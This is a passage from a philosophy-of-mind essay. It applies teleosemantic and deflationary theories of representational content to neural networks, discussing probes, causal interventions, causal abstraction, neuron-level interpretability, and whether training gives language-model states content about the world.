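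Egan illustrates this with Visua, an imaginary mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism's states correlate with shadows, which also helps its owner see. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Egan imagines the book selling badly because readers on each planet have to work out how edgedows relate to the things around them. Describing the states as representing edges is better on Earth because it answers the questions people there are asking.

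In the stream example, the mechanism computes XOR whichever reading we adopt. Egan also counts reliable correlations between internal states and the environment as part of the scientific theory, so she can include the fact that M is normally 0 when the food is on the east bank. The same fact decided between the ordinary and reversed readings. For Egan, it explains the animal's success without content, and "food on the east bank" is a convenient summary of it.

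Shea replied to Egan by appealing to the conditions that cause success. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) instead accepts Egan's demanding standard and tries to meet it. He agrees that content is part of a scientific theory only if researchers use it to tell states apart and something other than convenience determines it.

Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of macaque brain cells that respond to faces. The researchers described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of these 50 numbers, with most of the weight on shape in some cells and on appearance in others. Heemskerk argues that both types of cell compute the same function, so the researchers must be telling them apart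 by what they represent.

Egan could reply that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk answers that the weights are arbitrary numbers until we know which features of a face they apply to. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the features are contents, because Egan already allows the theory to mention what each cell correlates with.

Heemskerk therefore needs a reason to treat content as more than correlation, and he appeals to what the rest of the brain can use. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 as 50. A researcher could use the neuron's firing to distinguish the two colours, but the rest of the brain could not. Heemskerk limits a state's content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can extract. A change in content would then change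 how the system performs its task or how well it does so. He accepts that some indeterminacy will remain, and considers it harmless if it makes no difference to the explanation.

Chang and Tsao used the activity of about 200 face cells to reconstruct the faces that monkeys were seeing. This shows what information researchers can extract from the cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkeys' brains extract the same information in the same way.

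Heemskerk's limits also narrow down the content of M less than that of the face cells. If later stages use only information about the food's location, the limits can show that M concerns that location and not, say, the temperature of the water. But a state that carries information about whether the food is on the east bank carries exactly as much about whether it is on the west bank. To find out which of these M = 0 represents, we still have to look at when it occurs or find a use of M that doesn't depend on K.

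## How the contents of hidden states in neural networks are tested

In the stream example, M's causes could settle what it represented, and so could a use of M that didn't involve K, but success alone could not. Researchers can investigate both causes and uses in artificial neural networks, because they can record any hidden state on any input, change it, and run the network again. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only the computing power their tools require limits this access. Researchers still need an argument to infer a state's content from such measurements, because most hidden states affect the output differently in different contexts.

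### From a hidden state to the next word

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces one new token at a time. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within each position using many neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers the model keeps for each position. After the last layer, a final step turns this list into a probability for every possible next token.

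*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes what a neuron adds to the stream as the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers. Some of this may reach the final step unchanged and favour certain words directly. But every later layer also reads the stream, and how it uses the neuron's contribution depends on what else the stream contains. A state in an early layer may therefore favour one word in one prompt, a different word in another, and none in a third.

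Researchers also have to choose which vehicle to test. It could be a single neuron's activation or a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations or of many numbers in the stream.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property while a system performs a task:

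1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern can misrepresent the property.

A mediated state can meet all three, because the use criterion doesn't require the information to lead to any particular output.

Harding includes a condition on misrepresentation because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar conditions for information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That may be a good reason not to test for error separately, but a theory of representation still has to allow for error somewhere, or it runs into the disjunction problem.

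*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) sets a stricter standard, under which removing a representation should block the behaviour it enables. This would exclude many states in systems that can reach the same answer in two ways, even if those systems normally use both.

### Probes and top-activating inputs

To find out whether a hidden state carries information about a property, researchers can train a probe:

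1. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a small classifier to predict the property from the activations, without changing the network.
3. They measure the classifier's accuracy on new inputs.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that it is not obvious what a probe's high accuracy shows. The probe may, for example, have learned the task by itself. To check this, Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, in which they gave each word a random label. Suppose a probe identifies plural subjects 95 per cent of the time. If a probe of the same size is right 90 per cent of the time on the control task, it can evidently memorise words, and we learn little about the network from the 95 per cent. If it is right only 55 per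 cent of the time, the 95 per cent probably depends more on the network's activations.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it decodes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a rat in a maze. A researcher might easily decode the texture of the walls from the rat's brain, although texture makes no difference to finding the food. A signal can also carry information that an animal needs but can't yet use. The output of the retina, for example, carries information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process the signal much further before it can use that information.

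A probe also cannot separate properties that occur together. For this reason, Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies Fodor's disjunction problem to artificial networks. It also reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and a property grows as models get larger. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence in a large model, unless the researchers correct for the number of places where they could have found a match.

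Researchers who don't have a property in mind can instead collect the passages that activate a neuron or direction most strongly, then describe what they have in common. This can suggest contents nobody had thought to test for. But like a probe, this method only shows when the state occurs, and it ignores weaker activity that later layers may also use.

### The board in Othello networks

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves, though it had never received a picture or description of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this network to illustrate how probes can test whether a network carries information about something.

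Li and colleagues used probes to try to tell, from the activations of a network trained to predict Othello moves, whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer did well, so the researchers concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. They then altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on that board. This was evidence that the network used the information about the board to predict moves, as well as containing it.

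In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well after all if one asks a different question, which is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Some algebra shows why the question matters. Let *a* be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *b* be 1 if black is about to move and 0 if white is. The disc is black whenever *a* and *b* are equal. Suppose the network has one direction for *a* and another for *b*. A linear probe for "black" gives them weights *v* and *w* and answers "black" if *va + wb* is greater than some threshold *t*. To be right every time, it has to satisfy four conditions:

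| *a* | *b* | Disc | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Black | 0 > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | Black | *v + w* > *t* |
| 1 | 0 | White | *v* ≤ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | White | *w* ≤ *t* |

Adding the conditions for the black discs gives *v + w* > 2*t*, and adding those for the white discs gives *v + w* ≤ 2*t*. No weights can satisfy both, so the probe gets at least one of the four cases wrong. This is the XOR pattern from the example of the animal by the pond. A linear probe for *a* can get all four cases right.

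Legal moves in Othello depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. The early probes tested for the colour of each disc, which the network therefore had no need to keep in a simple form. A low score on a linear probe may show only that the researchers have described the content in terms that don't suit the network's task.

### Changing a state: the capital of the state containing Dallas

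Researchers test what a hidden state does by intervening on it. They can set it to zero, replace it with its value from another run, or add a direction to the residual stream to push the output a certain way (steering). Lindsey and colleagues used interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

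The researchers first built a replacement model, which approximates the original but has 30 million "features" in place of MLP neurons. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then traced how the active features influenced one another and grouped those with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour the word "Austin". A more direct path also led to "Austin" without passing through the "Texas" features.

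To check the diagram, the researchers returned to the original model and suppressed one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. They had fixed the groups and their labels before measuring any effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

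In the most informative test, the researchers found the "California" features that were active when the sentence mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then gave the model the Dallas sentence again, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for other places also changed the answer, although some that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

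Swapping the hidden state for Texas with the one for California gives good evidence that the model uses this hidden state as a step towards the answer. It is less clear that the hidden state represents Texas, because one that meant "the place whose capital is Austin" would have the same effect in this sentence. One could test this by making the same swap in sentences about the largest city or the governor of the state containing Dallas. If the answers all changed to the correct ones for California, that would suggest that the swapped-in hidden state represents California itself and not just the place whose capital is Sacramento.

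The shortcut also shows why Baker, Lansdell and Kording's standard is too strict for networks. If the shortcut were strong enough, the model might still answer "Austin" without the Texas state, even if that state had contributed to the answer when it was present.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successful ones. Some of the agreement between the diagram and the interventions follows automatically from how they intervene. They therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

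Steering can also mislead, because a strong enough push can produce a word by a route the network never uses on its own. If an intervention doesn't change the output, the information may still be in the network. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

### What an average can hide

Researchers often summarise a state's effects by averaging them over many inputs, which can hide the effects of a mediated state. Suppose that a model's internal state for Texas is active in 100 prompts, five of which ask for the capital. Removing the state lowers the probability of "Austin" by 80 percentage points in those five prompts and doesn't change it in the other 95, so the average effect on "Austin" is 4 points. Other prompts ask for the largest city or the governor, so the average effects on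 those answers are small too. The averages would make the state seem unimportant, though it may determine the answer in most of the prompts.

Effects in opposite directions are worse, because they can cancel out completely when averaged, as they did for the animal by the pond. Averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs would show that the state has an effect, but not which effect, since that depends on which other states are present.

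A state may also matter only at one position in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature, at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only when done at the line break. Averaging over ten positions would have made the effect look a tenth as large.

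*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens calculates Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output number would change if each number in a hidden state changed slightly, and averages them over many positions. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. It describes a new version that sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights. This version is better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

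The improvement comes mostly from discarding the clusters that give poor readouts. The new version still uses one combined table for each layer, so it cannot show that the same state has different effects in different contexts. Researchers have to keep the contexts separate to see that.

### Whether a state plays the part of a variable

Causal abstraction tests a state against a complete hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements. The hypothesis specifies how other variables affect the result, so it predicts that the state will have a different effect in each context.

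Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from psychology. A person, animal or network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if the objects in the second pair match, and otherwise 0.
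- The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and otherwise "no".

No answer follows from B₁ alone. To find out whether a hidden state plays the part of B₁, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, but fix the hidden state to the value it would have had on another input, and let the later layers continue from there. The algorithm predicts what should happen:

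| | First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | Circle, circle | Star, star | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Other input | Circle, square | Star, moon | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Input with B₁ from the other input | Circle, circle | Star, star | 0 | 1 | No |

Both inputs normally lead to "yes", but the combination should lead to "no". If the state carried only the final answer, swapping it would replace one "yes" with another and change nothing. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

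An interchange intervention uses only values that the state takes on real inputs, so it avoids some of the problems with pushing a feature far outside its usual range. It also tests more than whether the algorithm and the network give the same answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match.

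This method would rule out the reversed reading of the stream animal's states, because the algorithm also specifies which inputs produce each value. The method therefore relies on an assumption about what the inputs represent.

Networks can learn the task with the two pairs through ordinary training. When researchers looked for B₁ and B₂ in one such network, they could not match either to a set of neurons. They found both after rotating the space of activations, which means looking at directions instead of individual neurons. In an invented example with two neurons, neuron 1 has activation B₁ + B₂ and neuron 2 has activation B₁ − B₂. Each neuron depends on both variables, but the sum of the activations depends only on B₁ and the difference only on B₂.

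| B₁ | B₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron alone follows B₁, but half their sum always equals it. Changing B₁ from 1 to 0 without affecting B₂ requires lowering the values of both neurons by 1.

This freedom to choose directions leads to the main objection to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if one allows any translation between activations and variables, however complicated, then every network implements every algorithm under fairly weak conditions. These are that the network gives the right answers, is large enough to contain the algorithm, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next. Without limits on the translation, a successful match would therefore be no evidence of which variables a network really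 has.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues think it is better to prefer translations that help to predict what a network will do on new inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues on tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two others. Locating the variables with linear methods helped to predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the researchers changed incidental details, such as the currency. The most contrived translations are unlikely to help with such predictions. But allowing only linear methods may exclude some real variables, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned clearly nonlinear encodings.

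Misrepresentation raises a related problem. Suppose the network gives the wrong answer because it treats one pair of different objects as matching. Relative to the original algorithm, the state for B₁ misrepresents the pair. But an algorithm that differs only in counting this pair as matching fits the network perfectly, and on that algorithm the state is correct and only the answer is wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, with this pair in place of Joan's fox.

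Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the original algorithm. It is simpler, and the network may belong to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, as in Buckner's theory. Neither reason comes from the interchange interventions. Those can establish that a state carries information and that the network uses it, but applying Harding's criterion of misrepresentation also requires judging which algorithm the network is failing to carry out correctly.

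### Describing a feature by its inputs or its outputs

Many descriptions of features and neurons are based only on the inputs that activate them most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) compared these with descriptions based on outputs, such as the words that become more likely when one strengthens a feature. The output-based descriptions better captured a feature's effect on the model's output. Combining both kinds gave the best predictions of when a feature would be active and what it would do.

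An input-based description of a neuron can be incomplete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favours the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little else in common. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

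Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a similar mistake about a neuron that responds to the Titanic. A tool reported that the neuron also had several unrelated functions, but it had analysed only the text before each activation. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat".

Producer-based and consumer-based theories would treat these descriptions differently. On a consumer-based theory, the two uses of the "John" neuron share a success condition, which is that "John" is the right continuation. A producer-based theory would have to find something that the inputs share, and the best candidate may be a complicated condition that amounts to the same thing. (Whether such a state is about a person or only about the next word depends partly on how training shaped it.)

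The output-based method works best for states close to the output, which directly make particular words more likely. A state for Texas that acts through many later states might make few words more likely by itself, and the words it made more likely on average could be a poor guide to its content.

### Single neurons as vehicles

For several years, most researchers doubted that individual neurons were useful to study, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into features that are easier to interpret.

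*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakened this view. It found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and it used neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's outputs.

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that most neurons had been understandable all along. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. These figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

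According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as one that responds to a V shape found in both. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. "V shape" is a simpler description than "cat or car", but on a consumer-based theory, a property shared by the inputs isn't enough to settle what the neuron represents. That also depends on whether later neurons use its signal to find V shapes, cats or cars.

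*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's post, tests such descriptions more directly in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers then traced what activated each neuron and how later neurons used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This procedure suits mediated states well because it separates a neuron's different roles.

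Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, and tested whether the descriptions could predict its activity. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. Agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is better evidence that the descriptions had captured what activates the neurons.

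It is less certain that larger models are simpler to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

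Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally concern something related to the fact.

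This suggests a way to reconcile these results with those from the network whose variables appeared only after a rotation. Each neuron can make a regular contribution that can be described briefly, while the variable that later layers use is the sum of many such contributions. The vehicle of "Texas" in the Dallas example could then be a direction in the residual stream, even if every neuron that adds to it has a clear function.

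## What training makes a network's states about

We need to know what a network's states are for before we can say that it has misrepresented a pair of objects rather than correctly carried out an odd algorithm. Teleosemanticists usually explain what an animal's states are for by appealing to natural selection. A trained network has no ancestors, but a procedure called gradient descent has repeatedly changed its weights (the numbers that set how strongly one state affects the next) to reduce its errors. Whether this history can give a function to a state deep inside the network depends on how gradient descent treats states that have no output of their own.

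### How gradient descent reaches a hidden state

The smallest network with a hidden state has one input *x*, one hidden state *h* and one output *y*, where *h* = *w*₁ · *x* and *y* = *w*₂ · *h*. Suppose *x* is 1, *w*₁ is 0.5 and *w*₂ is 2, so *h* is 0.5 and *y* is 1. The right output, or target, is 2, so the squared error, (*y* − 2)², is 1.

The gradient on a weight is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. To find it for *w*₁, we work backwards from the output:

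1. The error changes with *y* at the rate 2(*y* − 2), which is −2.
2. *y* changes with *h* at the rate *w*₂, which is 2, so the error changes with *h* at the rate −4.
3. *h* changes with *w*₁ at the rate *x*, which is 1, so the gradient on *w*₁ is −4.

The minus sign means a larger *w*₁ would reduce the error. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. If the multiple is 0.1, *w*₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The gradient on *w*₂ is −2 times *h*, or −1, so *w*₂ rises to 2.1. The output is then 1.89, much closer to 2.

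Nobody specified what *h* should be. Training changes it only because of its effect on *y* at step 2. The table compares the original network with three others that have the same input and target.

| What the output does with *h* | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *y* | Gradient on *w*₁ | Gradient on *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Doubles it and reverses its sign | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 12 | −3 |
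| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ignores it, and *h* is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second network, training lowers *h* instead of raising it. In the third, training doesn't change *h*, although the error is four times as large as in the original. Training doesn't shape a state that no later part of the network uses. If such a state happened to correlate with some property, its training history would give us no reason to say it represented that property. This may not last, because the gradient on *w*₂ is −2. After one step *w*₂ is 0.2, and training begins to change *h* as well.

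A small addition makes *h* a mediated state. Suppose a context *c*, either 1 or −1, multiplies *h* on its way to the output, so that *y* = *c* · *w*₂ · *h*. The target is 2 when *c* is 1 and −2 when *c* is −1. With the original weights, *h* now pushes the output in opposite directions in the two contexts, like the visual state of the animal by the pond. But the gradient on *w*₁ is −4 in both, because changing the context reverses both the error and the effect of *h*, and the two reversals cancel out. A state can therefore have a consistent role in training even when it has no consistent effect on the output. Here, every training example pushes *h* the same way, although the effects of *h* on the output average to zero.

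### How far training resembles selection

Landau and Keren compare AI systems to the duplicate that lightning assembles in a swamp, since neither has evolved. They argue that learning and design, like evolution, can give states content if the states reliably help to guide successful behaviour. Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics!* states the theory without mentioning biology, as the claim that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this formulation, a map is about a town because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the town. The amount of information each carries about the other can't explain why the map is about the town rather than the reverse, because it is the same in both directions. Similarly, gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to fit the data and leaves the data unchanged.

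Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that training is a kind of selection, although a single network is not a population and does not reproduce. Cumulative selection, on this account, needs three things:

- The features of a system vary randomly.
- Some states of the system last longer than others.
- A state lasts about as long as the states just before it, so that improvements can build on one another.

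Arthur's simplest example is a single lock with 23 wheels of letters, which someone spins once a second to find a particular phrase. Spinning every wheel each time would take about 10²⁵ years, but the search takes about ten minutes if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter.

In a network, the features are the weights. They vary because each training step uses a random sample of the data. Weights that produce larger errors change faster. In the two-weight network, the first step raised *w*₁ by 0.4, but the second would raise it by less than 0.05.

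However, the gradient gives the variation a direction, so it is not purely random. Arthur compares this to selective breeding and thinks including it does little harm. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* regards it as the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but not one that matters to teleosemantics. Both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

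A new variant in a population has to exist and help its owner before it can spread, whereas the gradient on *w*₁ reflects the effect a larger *h* would have before any network has one. But the next step of training depends on what the larger *h* did. If it made the output too high, the gradient changes sign and the step lowers *h*. So a state that survives a long training run usually does so partly because of its past effects, which is what an etiological function requires.

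A state can last without having a function. In the third network in the table, *w*₁ has no effect for as long as *w*₂ is 0, so it stays at 0.5 and has no function. Arthur defines an adaptation as whatever makes a state last longer, but a theory of content needs the narrower idea of a state that lasts because of what it contributes.

### Whether the use has to come first

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system first comes to have states that it uses according to what they are about. Wu thinks an appeal to selection can't answer this, because teleosemantics derives a state's content from its history in a system that already uses the state to guide behaviour. Wu accepts that this history may explain which content the state has, but argues that it can't explain how any content arose, since a system without representations lacks this kind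 of organised use.

The table gives a partial answer. The gradient on *w*₁ is proportional to *w*₂, so how much training changes the state depends on how much the output uses it. The gradient on *w*₂ is proportional to *h*, so how much training changes that use depends on the state. If both weights start at 0, as in the last row, training never changes either of them. If they start at small random values, *h* already affects the output slightly before it is useful, and training improves the state and its use together. Signals and responses develop together in the same way in Skyrms's signalling games.

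Wu would probably reply that multiplying *h* by 2 is not a use that depends on what *h* is about. Wu distinguishes representations from statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data. A representation must be about something, must affect the system because of what it is about, and must be able to be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu grants that training produces statistical encodings but thinks it is an open question whether it also produces representations.

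This reply is stronger against some theories than others. On Papineau's and Shea's theories, using a state because of its content consists in a pattern of use that succeeds because the state matches some condition, and nothing more. If they are right, this use can develop gradually from something that isn't yet representation. Someone who thinks sensitivity to content requires more will find the same gap in Papineau's and Shea's accounts of frogs.

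### Text, beliefs or the world

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning (or post-training), they train it further on examples of good answers, or on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Text and ratings are enough for both stages, so it is unclear whether the model's states acquire functions that concern the world.

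The 2026 conference paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that they do not. Its argument is roughly this:

1. A state represents what its history of selection gave it the function of carrying information about.
2. Pre-training selects states for information about which words occur together.
3. Fine-tuning selects states for information about what people believe, as they express it in texts and ratings.
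4. So the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics of text, and fine-tuning redirects them to human beliefs.

The paper adds that a model may be able to deal competently with the world without having states about it, at least as far as understanding is concerned.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept something like the first premise but reject the next two. They distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) states that, for this approach to succeed, the model must have functions directed at particular things in the world, and representing those things must help it perform them.

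Their more tentative argument, about pre-training, starts from the fact that there are many more descriptions of situations than situations. Suppose a text expresses 100 facts, each in 50 ways. A network could memorise all 5,000 sentences, or it could combine 100 states for the facts with 50 for the ways of phrasing them. The second method needs far less capacity, so training should favour it when the network can find it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* makes the similar point that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words.

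Papineau's schema helps show what is right about this, because it separates the end a behaviour serves from the condition the state behind it represents. Similarly, the end of pre-training could be entirely textual while the states that serve it are about something else. The second premise of the argument against content about the world therefore needs more support than the fact that the model's task is to predict text.

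Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is the Othello network, whose states for the squares of the board are correct or incorrect depending on the position in the game. But the position follows from the rules and the moves in the transcript, so a network trained on computer-generated transcripts, with no board or players, could develop the same states. The example is good evidence that a state can be about something more abstract than the statistics of moves, but weaker evidence that training on text can produce states about physical things, because facts about those things do not follow from the text in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument from pre-training to work only in limited domains.

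Ordinary text also contains mistakes, and pre-training favours a model that reproduces them over one that predicts the facts. Suppose that 70 of 100 passages about a battle give the wrong year and 30 give the right one. Training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives the wrong year a probability of 0.7 and the right year 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives the right year 0.9 and the wrong year 0.1 has an average loss of 1.64.

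### What the raters add

Fine-tuning can reverse this preference. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. A state that carries information about when the battle took place now helps to produce the answers that judges choose, so training keeps it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its function is to carry information about the battle. The state can have this function even if the model is unreliable, and when it leads to a wrong answer, it misrepresents the date.

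Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics earned its credibility from animals that selection favoured for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for adequate language. Any connection their training history has with the world therefore comes from the people who rate their answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter the texts and ratings as they like, so nothing guarantees that a model's states keep any relation to the facts.

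The missing guarantee does not seem to matter. Someone could also raise frogs on pellets, but that wouldn't change what explained the success of frogs that lived on insects. It also doesn't seem to matter that the model learns about the world through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a later blog post about their paper that we learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony and instruments.

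Cojocariu's objection is harder to answer, because the state might represent a judge's belief about the battle rather than the battle itself. Suppose the judges work from memory and most believe the wrong year. Training will then favour the wrong year, although the instructions were to choose the true answer. When the judges are right, the facts explain the model's success only because the judges' beliefs match them. Shea's test for unmediated explanations therefore favours the belief over the battle as the content.

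Comparing many judges, as success semantics compares many aims, rules out that a state represents any one judge's belief, because judges make different mistakes. But it does not rule out that the state represents what most judges believe. That is also common to the successes, and it fits them better than the facts do whenever most judges are wrong.

The answer may therefore depend on where the ratings come from. If developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a test when run, the reward depends on what the program does rather than on anyone's belief about it. States that track what the program will do are then in much the same position as a frog's signal. The case is closer to this when judges check dates in an archive before they choose than when they rely on memory. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention models trained on images, language and a robot's movements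 together. Some of these models' states survive training because they help the model choose actions that have the right results. In their view, adding a camera or a body is not enough for this, because a model can learn patterns in pixels just as it can in words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model might acquire functions while it is answering a prompt. A pre-trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. On one theory, its layers carry out something like gradient descent on the examples. If the examples concern the world, this process might select states for tracking the world. These functions would be short-lived, since nothing in the weights would preserve them after the prompt. It is also unclear whether an earlier success explains why the state is there, or only why the model computed it that way once.

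### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that all of these accounts derive functions from the wrong source. AI systems are artefacts, and people's intentions help to determine what artefacts are for. On this view, a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

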